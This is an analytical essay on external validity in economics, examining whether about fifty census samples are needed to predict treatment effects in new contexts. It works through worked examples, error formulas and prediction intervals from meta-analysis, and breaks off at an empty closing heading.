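# How many experiments are needed to predict a treatment effect somewhere new

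## What it means to carry an effect from one place to another

External validity is the extent to which a finding from one experiment holds for other people, places and times. It matters whenever a government, hospital or school decides about a treatment using evidence from elsewhere. A randomised trial gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect among its participants. Andrews and Oster (2019), in *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias*, point out that the average effect in the population of interest may differ.

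Repeating an experiment in more places should make it safer to predict the effect in the next place, but it is far from obvious how many repetitions are enough. *From Local to Global* (Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii, 2018), a study of census data, gives one answer, at least fifty samples. To judge that number, we first need to define some terms, partly because "sample" can mean several things and partly because some kinds of evidence can't settle the question, however much of it we have.

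### Effects, experiments and contexts

Suppose three towns, Ashby, Borley and Carrow, have each tried a job-training programme, and the council of a fourth town, Denholm, is considering adopting it. The treatment is a place on the programme, and the outcome is a person's earnings in the following year. Each resident $i$ has two potential outcomes: $Y_i(1)$, earnings with the training, and $Y_i(0)$, earnings without it. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) defines the individual causal effect as the difference $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. Nobody observes this difference, because a person either takes the training or does not. A treatment effect is the average of these differences over a population, such as all unemployed adults in Ashby.

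An experiment recovers that average by assigning the training at random. The people with and without it then differ only by chance, so the gap between their average earnings estimates the treatment effect. The University of Glasgow's *New framework for natural experiments* (2025) defines a natural experiment as an event or process outside the researcher's control that divides a population into groups. If Borley had more applicants than places and its council drew lots, that would be a natural experiment. Dehejia and colleagues call both kinds "experiments" because carrying the result elsewhere poses the same problem for both.

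A context is one place and time where someone has measured an effect or could measure one, such as Ashby in 2024. Reference samples are contexts with a measured effect that the council can use for its prediction. Here they are Ashby, Borley and Carrow, which together make up the evidence base. Denholm is the target. Covariates are measured features of people or contexts. Individual covariates, such as age, schooling or recent employment, vary among the people of one town. Context covariates, such as the local unemployment rate, have a single value for everyone in the town.

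Effect heterogeneity means true differences in a treatment's effect between people or contexts, as opposed to differences between estimates caused by sampling noise. *Predicting the efficacy of future training programs using past experiences* (Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer, 2005) lists three reasons why training programmes might have different effects in two towns. The towns' residents may differ. Programmes with the same name may also differ, with classroom teaching in one town and help with job search in the other. Finally, a programme that enrols every eligible person can have a different effect from one that enrols a few, for instance if its graduates compete for the same vacancies.

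### A million people in one town

The size of an evidence base can mean the number of people in each sample, the number of samples, or the number of distinct contexts those samples cover, and people often confuse the three. The census study includes about 11.8 million women in total, in 142 samples from 61 countries.

A larger sample reduces noise. In a trial with $n$ people, half of them trained, the standard error of the estimated effect (its typical distance from the truth) is $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of earnings within each group. If $\sigma$ is \$5,000, a trial of 1,000 people in Ashby has a standard error of about \$316, and a trial of a million people has one of \$10. Suppose the larger trial estimates the effect at \$700. The council of Denholm would then know the effect in Ashby almost exactly but would still have no evidence of how it varies between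 towns, because all million people lived with Ashby's unemployment rate, employers and trainers. The data would look the same whether the training raised earnings by \$700 everywhere or by \$700 in Ashby and not at all in Denholm.

Hoshino (2026) proves in *Identifying and Measuring Treatment-Effect Heterogeneity across Sites through Within-Site Randomization* that researchers can learn how much effects vary between sites as the number of sites grows, even if the number of people at each site stays fixed. This requires enough sites that randomise within their own population, so that researchers can compare treated and untreated people from the same site.

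The difference between samples and distinct contexts is easier to overlook. If Ashby runs its trial in three successive years, it produces three samples. These are technically three contexts too, since time is part of the definition, but they are hardly distinct because the employers are the same and the unemployment rate has barely moved. We may learn something from them about drift over time, but very little about other towns.

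Even distinct contexts don't always separate the features that matter. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) gives a small two-site example that also applies to the towns. Suppose the residents are alike everywhere and the effect changes linearly with each feature of a town. Ashby has 4% unemployment and 10% of its jobs in manufacturing, Borley has 8% and 20%, and the true effects are \$700 and \$1,900. Four more points of unemployment and ten more points of manufacturing together add \$1,200, but the two trials can't show how much each contributes.

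For a town with 12% unemployment and 20 points more manufacturing than Ashby, the division between the two features doesn't matter. Both differ from Ashby's levels by twice as much as Borley's do, so the prediction is \$3,100. Denholm has 8% unemployment and 10% manufacturing, so its prediction is \$700 plus the unemployment part, which could be anything. If the council assumes that neither feature contributes more than \$1,000 in either direction, the unemployment part must lie between \$200 and \$1,000, and Denholm's effect between \$900 and \$1,700. That range depends on the assumption, which no number of extra participants in Ashby and Borley could replace. More generally, $S$ sites provide at most $S-1$ independent comparisons. Boyarsky and colleagues conclude that when the site-level variables outnumber those comparisons, the target's effect often remains undetermined even when every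 source effect is known exactly.

### Three conditions

Hotz and colleagues give conditions under which experience in one location is enough to determine the average effect in another. Dehejia and colleagues extend these conditions to many reference contexts, writing $W$ for individual covariates and $V$ for context covariates. $T$ is 1 for a person who gets the training and 0 for one who does not, and $D$ is 1 for a resident of the target and 0 for a resident of a reference context. The sign $\perp$ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "given".

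- Valid experiments: $T \perp (Y(0), Y(1)) \mid V, W, D = 0$. Among people in the reference towns with the same covariates, getting a place on the programme has nothing to do with how they would have fared with it or without it.
- Unconfounded location: $D \perp (Y(0), Y(1)) \mid V, W$. Once covariates are equal, no systematic difference in potential outcomes remains between Denholm's residents and the others.
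- Overlap: for some $\delta > 0$, $\delta < \Pr(D = 0 \mid V = v, W = w) < 1 - \delta$ at all covariate values $(v, w)$. The lower bound does the work in prediction. For every kind of person in Denholm, in Denholm's circumstances, the reference samples must contain counterparts.

If all three hold, the target's effect is

$$\tau_{\text{target}} = E\big[\,E[Y \mid T=1, D=0, V, W] - E[Y \mid T=0, D=0, V, W]\;\big|\; D=1\,\big].$$

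The inner part of the formula is the difference in average earnings between trained and untrained people in the reference towns, computed separately for each combination of covariates. Valid experiments make that difference a causal effect. Unconfounded location lets us use it as the effect on people in Denholm with the same covariates, and overlap ensures that we can compute it for every combination found there. The outer expectation then averages the differences, weighting each by how common its combination is in Denholm.

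Suppose that recent employment is the only feature that changes the effect. In Ashby, the training adds \$400 for people who worked in the past year and \$1,000 for people who did not. Half the participants belong to each group, so the average effect is \$700. In Denholm, only a fifth worked in the past year, so the predicted average effect is $0.2 \times 400 + 0.8 \times 1000 = 880$ dollars.

A weaker version of unconfounded location is enough to predict the effect. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, note that only the average effect given covariates has to match. The prediction would still hold if wages in Denholm were \$2,000 higher both with and without training. The treatment and the measurement of the outcome must also be the same in both places, a requirement that the review includes and the notation above assumes. If Denholm's course were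 longer, or its earnings came from a survey instead of tax records, adjusting for covariates would not be enough to justify the prediction.

### Why location is the weak point

Researchers can make experiments valid by design because they control random assignment. They can check the data for overlap in individual covariates. Where overlap fails, Hotz and colleagues allow the analyst to narrow the target to people who have counterparts and predict only for them.

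Unconfounded location is the condition that usually fails. Guaranteeing it would require assigning people to towns at random, which is not practical. Randomly assigning training within Ashby doesn't help, and neither does picking Ashby at random from a list of towns. Without random assignment to towns, the analyst must measure every feature that both changes the effect and differs between the places, which is why *Reweighting the RCT for generalization* (2022) describes unconfounded location as probably the most important assumption in generalizing an effect. The assumption also can't be tested without outcomes from the target.

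Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026) show in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* that the bias from a missing feature equals the strength with which the feature changes the effect, multiplied by the difference in its distribution between trial and target. Suppose the training is worth \$600 more to people with a car, who can reach more employers, and nobody recorded car ownership. If 70% of Ashby's participants have a car and 40% of otherwise similar people in Denholm do, the prediction is too high by $600 \times 0.3 = 180$ dollars. Such omissions seem to be common in practice. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, cite several comparisons with experimental benchmarks in which adjusting for observed covariates was not enough.

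Measuring more covariates may not solve the problem, because context covariates can violate overlap. If unemployment changes the effect of training, it belongs in $V$. But each town has only one unemployment rate, so unless a reference town has the same rate as Denholm, the reference samples include nobody in Denholm's circumstances. Hotz and colleagues observe that such variables automatically fail the overlap condition. *Data Integration in Causal Inference* (2021) similarly notes that when people from some area had no chance of entering the study, overlap holds only if location is irrelevant once the other covariates are equal.

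So an analyst with few contexts must either leave the unemployment rate out and hope that this is harmless, or include it and rely on a heterogeneity model, a fitted formula that predicts the effect from covariates. The formula estimates the effect at unemployment rates between those of the towns studied. With only two rates, the analyst can fit at most two parameters, enough for a straight line, and has no data left to check whether the line is wrong. More towns allow a more realistic curve, but making no assumptions about its shape would require many different unemployment rates.

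### Predicting a context whose answer is already there

Unconfounded location can't be tested for Denholm, but the analyst can rehearse the prediction on Carrow, which has had its own trial. The analyst sets aside Carrow's outcomes, keeps its covariates, and predicts its effect from Ashby and Borley. The prediction error is the predicted effect minus the effect found in Carrow's trial. The analyst repeats this for each town that has had a trial, which gives one error per town.

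This test works for any prediction method. A pooled average predicts the mean effect of all the remaining reference samples, regardless of the target. A nearest-case rule uses the effect from the sample that is most similar or geographically closest. A heterogeneity model predicts the effect from the covariates. Because every method is tested on the same left-out towns, their errors are directly comparable.

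Hotz and colleagues add a way to help identify why a prediction fails. They use four training programmes from the 1980s, in Arkansas, Virginia, San Diego and Baltimore, and predict the outcomes in each place from the other three, separately for trainees and controls. Controls received no training in any of the four places, so if the adjusted prediction is wrong for them, the covariates have not captured how the people or the local economies differ. If it is accurate for controls but wrong for trainees, the more likely cause is a difference between the programmes.

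The effect measured in Carrow is itself a noisy estimate, so even a perfect prediction of the true effect would show some error. If the evidence base includes an earlier sample from Carrow, that sample remains when the later one is removed, which can make the test easier than predicting the effect in a town with no trials at all.

Part of the error would remain however many experiments were run, because two towns with identical recorded covariates can still have different true effects. Dehejia and colleagues call this intrinsic variation. More reference samples improve the estimate of the average effect among towns with covariates like Denholm's. They do not show how far Denholm departs from that average, though a new and better covariate might.

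Whether an evidence base is sparse or rich depends on how many reference samples it has relative to the number of features that change the effect. Five towns with well-spread unemployment rates could be a fairly rich base for a programme whose effect depends only on unemployment, and roughly linearly. Forty towns could be a sparse base if the effect depends on a dozen features and on how they combine. Nobody has the full list of features in advance, so calling a base rich or sparse is partly a guess. Large errors in predicting the effect in left-out towns are one of the few signs that the base is sparser than assumed.

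## Where the figure of fifty samples comes from

Researchers need a treatment that many places have tried and measured in the same way to see how predictions improve with more experiments. Randomised trials rarely provide one. In a post for the IGC, a research centre for development economics, Rajeev Dehejia, Cristian Pop-Eleches and Cyrus Samii explained that no trial had more than a dozen replications at the time, so they instead used a natural experiment that occurs in every family with two children.

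### Two boys, two girls, or one of each

Many parents want at least one son and one daughter, so parents of two boys or two girls are more likely to have a third child. Joshua Angrist and William Evans used this in a 1998 study of American census data. A child's sex is random unless parents intervene, so comparing mothers of two same-sex children with mothers of a boy and a girl works like a randomised trial.

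Dehejia and colleagues repeated the comparison with records from IPUMS-International, which collects censuses from around the world and recodes them so that their variables match. The treatment is having a first two children of the same sex. The outcomes are whether the mother has more than two children and whether she works. The data cover married women aged 21 to 35 with at least two children, the oldest under 18. Each context is one country in one census year, which gives 142 samples for fertility and 128 for work. The number of countries is 61 in the text but only 53 in the appendix's list. The larger figure probably comes from an earlier version with more samples.

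On average, the treatment raises the probability of having more than two children by about 4 percentage points, but the effect varies widely. The estimated effect is 6.1 percentage points in the United States in 1980, 2.7 in Brazil in the same year, 15.0 in China in 1990 and practically zero in Uganda in 2002.

Sampling noise can't explain a spread this wide. A standard check, Cochran's Q, adds up the squared distances of the estimates from their weighted average, with each distance measured in standard errors. If the true effect were the same everywhere, Q would be about 141 for 142 samples, but it is 13,998. For mothers' work, Q is 224 against an expected 127, a much weaker sign that the true effect varies. All 128 effects on work lie between −0.023 and 0.025, and only about a tenth of them differ significantly from zero.

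The natural experiment is less sound in countries where parents select the sex of their children, because the treatment is no longer random. Versions of the study from 2015 and 2017 repeated the main test without China, India, Nepal and Vietnam and found similar patterns.

### Predicting each census from the earlier ones

In the accumulation test, the analyst predicts the effects in each census year using only results from earlier years. For the 1980 censuses, that means results from 1979 and earlier. The analyst then checks the predictions against the 1980 results, adds those results to the evidence, and predicts the effects for 1981, continuing this way to the end of the data.

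Dehejia and colleagues make each prediction in four ways:

- The pooled average uses the average effect in all earlier samples.
- The error model picks the one earlier sample that it expects to give the smallest error and uses the effect found there.
- The nearest-other-country rule uses the effect from the geographically closest sample, leaving out the target's own earlier censuses.
- The nearest-country rule with own past allowed does the same but may use those earlier censuses.

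To build the error model, the analyst pairs up all the samples available so far and uses one member of each pair to predict the other, adjusting for individual covariates such as the mothers' age and education. A regression then relates the prediction errors to the distance between the two contexts and to their differences in parents' education, mothers' age, census year, income per person, women's employment, fertility, and the balance of boys and girls. For a new target, the analyst enters its differences from each earlier sample into the regression and chooses the sample with the lowest expected error.

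The study's "model-based approach" therefore still uses a single earlier result as its prediction. It works like a nearest-case rule in which the data determine which differences matter, whereas the heterogeneity models described earlier compute a new effect from the covariates.

The United States in 1990 shows how far apart the methods can land. Its measured effect was 0.062. The appendix lists 57 earlier censuses, whose effects average 0.030 if each counts equally, so a simple pooled average would have been 0.032 too low. The nearest other country with an earlier sample was Mexico, where the 1970 census gave 0.010, an error of −0.052. The American census of 1980 gave 0.061 and would have been almost exactly right. The study does not report which sample the error model chose. Had it picked France in 1982, with an effect of 0.049, the error would have been about −0.012. (These figures leave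 out the adjustment for individual covariates.)

Over the whole period, the error model's prediction error for fertility ranged from −0.05 to 0.08. From 1985 onwards, it ranged only from −0.03 to 0.02. By 1985, according to the study, 54 samples had accumulated.

One bad match can produce an error of 0.08, which is twice the average effect. The effect was 0.077 in Greece in 1971 and about zero in Costa Rica in 1973, so an analyst who used the Greek result to predict the Costa Rican one would have been wrong by nearly 0.08.

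The study shows results for the other three methods only as lines on a graph. Dehejia and colleagues describe the pooled average as much worse than the error model. Both geographical rules improved over time, and allowing reference samples from a country's own past helped markedly. Both still tended to do worse than the error model, particularly when there were few reference samples.

### From a graph to a number

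Dehejia and colleagues draw three conclusions from the test. First, prediction is difficult without enough experiments. The error model does well on average, but until around 1985 its reliability depends on which samples happen to be available each year. Second, rules of thumb become "somewhat reliable" once the evidence base is large enough. Third, the model tends to predict better than both the pooled average and the rules of thumb, whether the evidence base is small or large.

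The paper's closing advice gives a number for the first of these, stating that "at least fifty country-year samples were needed" before predictions became reliable. It adds that modelling heterogeneity matters most when data are sparse, while rules of thumb might be enough when data are rich. For an analyst with ten samples, then, the model matters most at the stage when the study found it unreliable.

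In the first version of the paper, from August 2015, Dehejia and colleagues reported the same two error ranges but neither "fifty" nor "54". They said only that predictions improve considerably with enough experiments. They also warned in the abstract that the remaining error was still meaningful relative to the size of the effect, a caveat that later abstracts omit. Both numbers appear in the March 2017 revision, where they also stress that their conclusions are "circumscribed by the data and application". They published the final article in the *Journal of Business & Economic Statistics* in 2021.

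The paper's assessment of the simple rules changed more between versions than its assessment of the error model. In the 2015 and 2017 versions, the nearest-other-country rule "performs well over the entire period", arguably as well as the error model, while allowing the use of a country's own past made the early predictions worse. The 2018 version reverses these findings. The error model's two ranges stayed the same to the second decimal, even though the later versions added the fertility rate to its covariates. That could mean that the result is very stable, or just that the sentence was carried over from an earlier draft.

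### Does the evidence support "at least fifty"?

The case for the number has four premises:

1. The error model's predictions were unreliable until about 1985 and reliable afterwards.
2. About fifty samples existed by 1985.
3. The growing number of samples caused the improvement.
4. An error of up to 0.03 is small enough to count as reliable.

If all four hold, this evidence base became adequate at around fifty samples. To say that fifty were *needed*, we must also assume that no other sensible method would have worked with fewer.

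The appendix lists 49 censuses from before 1985 and one from 1985 itself, so the base held 50 samples by the end of that year, not 54. The difference hardly matters for a round number, but the speed at which the count was rising matters more. Many countries hold their censuses around the start of a decade, so the base stayed at 27 samples from 1977 through 1979, jumped to 37 in 1980 and reached 45 by 1982. Dehejia and colleagues read the turning point off a graph and put it "around 1985", without a formal test or a threshold that the error had to meet. A reader who saw the swings end in 1980 would have reported a number in the thirties.

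The errors in the reported range of 0.02 to −0.03 seem to be yearly averages, because the graph has one line per method even though some years have a dozen censuses to predict. The Chinese census of 1990 supports this reading. Its effect was 0.150, and the highest effect in any earlier census was 0.081, also in China. A method that copies an earlier result would have missed by about 0.07, well outside the reported range. Adjusting for individual covariates could change the prediction somewhat, but probably not by enough to close the gap.

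Averaging across countries makes a method look more accurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If a method predicts 0.03 too much for one country and 0.03 too little for another, its average error for the year is zero. This doesn't help a government that wants to know the effect in its own country. So even if the range is right, it does not show that predictions for individual countries were within 0.03 after 1985.

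The test follows a single historical sequence, so the number of samples grows as the years pass. Other things also changed over that time, as the censuses in the appendix show. The last row of the table below comes from a cruder test, which anyone can run with the published effects. It predicts the effect in each census as the plain average of all earlier effects, with each census weighted equally, and then averages the errors within each year.

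| | Before 1985 | 1985 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Censuses to predict | 46 | 93 |
| Of these, censuses with an earlier one from the same country | 22 | 67 |
| Years with only one census to predict | 8 of 15 | 2 of 19 |
| Error model, range reported in the study | −0.05 to 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.02 |
| Plain average of earlier effects, range of yearly errors | −0.023 to 0.021 | −0.026 to 0.036 |

(The counts include every listed census from 1962 on. Missing covariates will have removed some from the study's own test.)

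In more than half of the early years, the graph's value comes from a single census, so a bad match is not averaged out. Values for later years are usually averages over several censuses. The line would therefore have become smoother after 1985 even if the individual predictions had not improved. I don't think this explains the whole improvement, because the effects covered a wider range in the later years. They ran from about zero to 0.081 before 1985 and from −0.012 to 0.150 afterwards, so in that respect the later effects were harder to predict.

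The study reports results only for censuses taken in chronological order, so the effect of sample count is mixed with the effect of time. To separate them, an analyst could draw ten censuses at random, predict the others, repeat this many times, and then do the same with twenty, thirty and so on. The average over many draws would show how error depends on the number of samples, and the spread between draws would show how much it depends on which censuses happened to be drawn.

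By the study's own measure, a crude rule with a handful of samples did about as well as the error model with fifty or more. That rule is the plain average in the table, which needs no covariates and no fitting. Its yearly errors were already within about 0.023 of zero before 1985, when it had between 3 and 48 earlier effects to draw on, and they did not shrink as that number grew. The nearest-other-country rule also performs well from the start in the 2015 and 2017 versions. The 2017 version reports both this result and the need for at least fifty samples.

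The plain average might do badly for individual countries. It predicts roughly 0.03 for everyone, which is far too low for Thailand in 1990 and too high for Uganda in 1991, and its yearly errors look small partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. These small yearly errors also fit poorly with the study's finding that pooling did much worse than the error model. The study may weight the samples by size or precision when it pools them, but the discrepancy is hard to resolve without published figures for the pooling line. Individual absolute errors for all four methods would resolve it.

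The early swings more likely happened because there was not yet enough data to estimate which differences matter, which led to some bad picks. The full regression has ten coefficients besides its constant. Twenty-seven samples can be paired in hundreds of ways, but they contain only 27 measured effects and so at most 26 independent comparisons between contexts. If so, fifty is roughly the number of samples one fairly demanding model needed to stabilize. A model with three covariates might have needed fewer, and one with thirty would probably have needed more.

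**Repeated censuses.** The 49 samples from before 1985 come from only 27 countries. France supplies four of them, and Brazil, Panama and the United States three each. Like repeated trials in Ashby, repeated censuses of one country reveal little about the others. A standard formula for clustered data gives a sense of the loss. If $n$ samples come in equal groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between true effects within a group, the samples are worth about

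$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones when we estimate an average. Here $n$ is 49 and $m$ averages 1.8. A correlation of 0.5 gives about 35 effective samples, and a correlation of 1 gives 27, the number of countries. The groups are not really equal, so this is only a rough guide, but "fifty samples" could easily mean thirty-odd distinct contexts.

Having several censuses from the same country also makes the test easier, as an earlier trial in Carrow would. Before 1985, just under half of the censuses to predict had an earlier census from the same country; afterwards, almost three quarters did. The error model could choose that earlier census. This can help a great deal where the effect is stable, as in the United States, where it stayed between 0.057 and 0.062 from 1980 to 2005, but it helps less where the effect changes, as in Venezuela, where it rose from 0.029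 in 1990 to 0.080 in 2001. Part of the improvement may still reflect better information about the same countries. Separately scoring the countries that are new to the data would show how large this part is.

The early samples were also spread unevenly across regions. Twenty-two of the 49 come from Latin America and the Caribbean, and only one, Guinea in 1983, comes from Africa. An analyst in 1985 therefore had almost no evidence about sub-Saharan Africa, where the effects in 17 later samples are mostly small.

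The average effect is 0.04, so errors of 0.02 and 0.03 are half and three quarters of the quantity being predicted. If the model predicts 0.04 for a new country, an error of 0.02 could mean the measured effect is only 0.02, and an error of 0.03 could mean it is 0.07. Such a prediction may be accurate enough for a decision that depends only on whether the effect is positive, but not if the treatment has to raise the outcome by at least 0.04 to justify its cost. Even with more than a hundred samples, the study's decision rule, which takes into account the whole range of plausible effects, would still recommend a new experiment.

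**Other treatments.** Dehejia and colleagues qualify their number with the words "for our data", and the data are unusual. The treatment is identical everywhere, the outcomes are defined the same way, and most samples are large. Trials of job training or teaching methods differ in what they deliver and how they measure it. This adds variation that the census data do not have, which would tend to raise the number of samples required. But Dehejia and colleagues regard fertility as a hard test because it depends so much on culture, and a treatment with a more uniform effect might need far fewer samples. The number also comes from the fertility outcome alone, as the text gives no separate error ranges for mothers' work.

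It seems fair to say that one method of choosing reference samples made large errors when the base was small and smaller ones after about 1985. It doesn't follow that a decision-maker needs fifty experiments.

### A follow-up on the same censuses

The census study deals with the effect of the sex mix itself. Angrist and Evans had used the sex mix to study how a third child affects whether the mother works, which is of more practical interest. Bisbee, Dehejia and colleagues (2017), in *Local Instruments, Global Extrapolation*, tried to predict that effect across 139 country-year censuses.

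Their method uses the sex mix as an instrumental variable, a source of random variation that makes some people more likely to get a treatment. In the United States in 1980, having two children of the same sex raised the probability of a third by 0.0609 and lowered the probability that the mother worked by 0.0077. Dividing the second number by the first gives an estimate that a third child reduced mothers' employment by about 13 percentage points. The estimate applies only to mothers who had a third child because the first two were of the same sex, which is why economists call it a local average treatment effect.

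Carrying such a ratio to another country is harder than carrying the effect of the sex mix. The mothers who have a third child because of the sex mix may be different people in each country. The ratio also becomes erratic where the sex mix has little effect on having a third child. In Ghana in 2000, the sex mix raised the probability of a third child by only 0.0012 and lowered that of working by 0.0033, which would imply that a third child reduces employment by an impossible 275 percentage points. The calculation also assumes that the sex mix affects work only through the third child. Dehejia and colleagues avoided instrumental variables in their own study because this assumption can fail. For example, two boys can share clothes, which changes what a family has to spend.

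To make the predictions, Bisbee and colleagues used a method from Angrist and Iván Fernández-Val's *ExtrapoLATE-ing*. The method assumes that measured characteristics of the mothers who respond to the nudge account for the differences between estimates. The analyst estimates the effect separately for each group of mothers, for instance by education, then reweights the groups to match the target.

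With "a sufficiently large reference sample", Bisbee and colleagues predicted the effect reasonably well, and accuracy depended on how similar the target and reference contexts were. They don't say in their summary how large is sufficient. The result makes it less likely that the improvement in the census study was peculiar to one outcome or one way of estimating effects. But three of the four researchers, most of the data and the underlying natural experiment are the same, so we can't tell from this result whether the number fifty would recur elsewhere.

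In 2018, Dehejia and colleagues called for "further extensions and replications" of their exercise. No independent team seems to have repeated the accumulation test with a different treatment since then, probably mainly because there are too few experiments. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (2024) notes that, with few exceptions, field experiments in economics cover only one or a few sites. *Transfer Estimates for Causal Effects across Heterogeneous Sites* (2023) also notes that the number of sites is not large in most practical settings, so researchers have to be pragmatic about how flexible a model they fit. Testing a threshold near fifty would require well over fifty measurements of the same treatment, because some of them have to serve as targets.

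## What counts as a reliable prediction

Whether fifty samples are enough depends on what a prediction has to achieve. Researchers use at least four standards, and an evidence base can meet one and fail another:

- Zero average error: over many targets, predictions that are too high and predictions that are too low cancel out.
- Small typical error: the prediction for a single target is usually close to its effect.
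- Correct coverage: 95% prediction intervals contain the target's effect 95% of the time.
- Right decisions: a government that acts on the prediction makes the same choice as one that knows the effect.

Zero average error is the easiest standard to meet. In the 1991 censuses, the effect on fertility was 0.100 in the United Kingdom and −0.006 in Uganda. A rule that predicts 0.047 for both countries has zero average error because it is 0.053 too low for the United Kingdom and 0.053 too high for Uganda. Each of these errors is larger than the average effect in the whole census study.

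Some of the study's own evidence is of this kind. When Dehejia and colleagues regress prediction errors on the differences between paired contexts, the expected error for fertility is 0.002 (standard error 0.007) where the contexts do not differ. They take this as consistent with unconfounded location. But the analysis has 14,641 pairs (121 × 121), so each census seems to be both reference and target for every other. If the Greek effect is 0.077 too high as a prediction for Costa Rica, the reverse prediction is too low by the same amount. The errors would therefore nearly cancel even if the covariates explained nothing, and only details such as the adjustment for individual covariates keep the average from being exactly zero.

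A prediction leads to the right decision if it falls on the same side of the critical effect as the true effect. The critical effect is the smallest effect that would justify the treatment. Suppose it is 0.02. A government that expects 0.04 and gets 0.10 is right to adopt the treatment, even though its prediction is off by 0.06. A government that expects 0.025 and gets 0.015 should not have adopted it, even though its prediction is off by only 0.01. In *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference*, Gechter, Samii and colleagues (2018) compare prediction methods by the decisions they lead to. They use cash-transfer experiments in other countries to predict the best policy for a new one, then evaluate that choice with the new country's own experiment. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* also focuses on decisions, and chooses sites so that the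 results support good recommendations for every candidate site.

### The error of a pooled average

For the pooled average, we can work out the typical error exactly. Suppose the true effect in context $k$ is $\mu + u_k$, where $\mu$ is the mean over all contexts and $u_k$ is the context's own departure from it, with variance $t^2$. An experiment there finds $\mu + u_k + e_k$, where the sampling noise $e_k$ has variance $s^2$. The true effect in the target is $\mu + u_0$, so the average of $K$ results misses it by

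$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(u_k + e_k) - u_0 .$$

If the departures and the noise are all independent, their variances add up, and the variance of the error is

$$t^2 + \frac{t^2 + s^2}{K}.$$

The first term arises because the target's effect differs from the mean. The second arises because the analyst is uncertain about the mean, and only this term shrinks with more samples. The typical error is the square root of the sum of the two terms.

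The table gives the typical error when the mean effect is 0.04 and the sampling noise is $s = 0.01$. It covers a treatment whose effects vary widely ($t = 0.03$) and one whose effects hardly vary ($t = 0.003$). The first case is fairly close to the census data on fertility, where the 142 published effects have a standard deviation of about 0.025.

| Reference samples | Typical error, t = 0.03 | Typical error, t = 0.003 |
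|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.0080 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.0055 |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.0045 |
| 50 | 0.030 | 0.0033 |
| Unlimited | 0.030 | 0.0030 |

When effects vary widely, adding more samples soon stops helping much. Going from two samples to ten lowers the typical error by about 0.006, and adding any number beyond ten lowers it by less than another 0.002. When effects hardly vary, the error comes mainly from noise, which averages out as samples are added, so the error falls by more than half between two samples and fifty. The effect on mothers' work is probably closer to the second case.

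The floor of 0.030 is the intrinsic variation for an analyst who uses no covariates. If covariates explain a share $R^2$ of the variance $t^2$, the floor falls to $t\sqrt{1-R^2}$. A covariate that explains a tenth of the variance lowers it from 0.030 to 0.0285, the same 5% reduction as going from ten samples to an unlimited number. Covariates that explain half the variance lower the floor to 0.021, and those that explain three quarters lower it to 0.015. These figures assume that the analyst already knows how the effect depends on the covariates, and learning this also takes many contexts.

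The formula also shows that a funder can gain by spreading a fixed number of participants over more sites. Each site's estimate becomes noisier, but $s^2/K$ stays the same, while $t^2/K$ falls. More and smaller sites are therefore better for the pooled average if opening a site costs nothing. In practice, opening more sites leaves less money for participants. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* treats this as a trade-off between external validity and statistical power.

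All of this assumes that the target resembles the reference contexts. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) calls this assumption exchangeability, meaning that before seeing the results, we expect the effects to differ but have no reason to expect a larger one in any particular context. A target poorer than every reference country may break this assumption, and the prediction error could then be much larger than the formula gives. Repeated censuses of one country also break the independence assumption, so they shrink the second term less than independent censuses would.

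In a test on left-out contexts, noise in the measured effect adds another $s^2$ to the variance and raises the typical error at fifty samples from 0.030 to 0.032.

### An interval for a new context

Reports that combine several trials usually give a confidence interval for the mean effect. With fifty samples and $t = 0.03$, that interval runs from about 0.031 to 0.049. This is a range for the average across contexts, so the effect in a new context could easily lie outside it. A 95% prediction interval for one new context runs from about −0.02 to 0.10.

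Higgins and colleagues show that the mean can be misleading on its own. They compare eight real trials of albumin for critically ill patients, whose results show no sign of heterogeneity, with 80 invented studies whose results vary enormously. The estimated mean and its standard error are identical in the two sets. A doctor could expect roughly the average effect in the first case but would have little idea what to expect in the second, despite having ten times as many studies.

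They propose the prediction interval

$$\hat\mu \pm q\,\sqrt{\hat t^{\,2} + \mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu)^2},$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the estimated mean, $\mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu)$ its standard error and $\hat t$ the estimated spread of true effects. The multiplier $q$ comes from a t-distribution with $K-2$ degrees of freedom. It is about 2.0 with fifty samples but 3.2 with five, which roughly allows for the difficulty of estimating $t$ from a few contexts. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes this choice of distribution as ad hoc. In the example, the interval with five samples runs from −0.07 to 0.15. More samples therefore narrow the interval considerably, even though they hardly change the typical error.

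The formula also assumes that true effects are normally distributed, but the census effects as a whole are not. Higgins and colleagues note that without any assumption about the distribution's shape, we can say only that at least 95% of true effects lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the mean. In the example, that range is −0.09 to 0.17, which is too wide to guide most decisions.

Seven trials of the antidepressant vortioxetine show how the two kinds of interval differ in practice. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) reanalyse them in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*. On a 60-point depression scale, a daily dose of 10 mg lowered scores by an average of 3.57 points more than a placebo, with a confidence interval from 2.17 to 4.97. Doctors generally regard two points as a meaningful improvement. The widest of the paper's prediction intervals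 runs from an improvement of 8.1 points to a worsening of 0.94. So the drug clearly works on average, but these trials don't rule out that it does nothing in some similar group of patients.

Mátrai and colleagues also tested whether 95% prediction intervals cover 95% of true effects. They simulated thousands of sets of studies with known effects, and even the best method achieved this coverage only on average. With five studies and substantial heterogeneity, 60% of its intervals covered more than 99% of true effects, while a few covered only 20 to 60%. A reader with a single published interval can't tell which kind it is. Nearly all the individual intervals came close to 95% only with about 100 studies, so fifty samples may be too few by this stricter standard.

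### Experiment or extrapolate?

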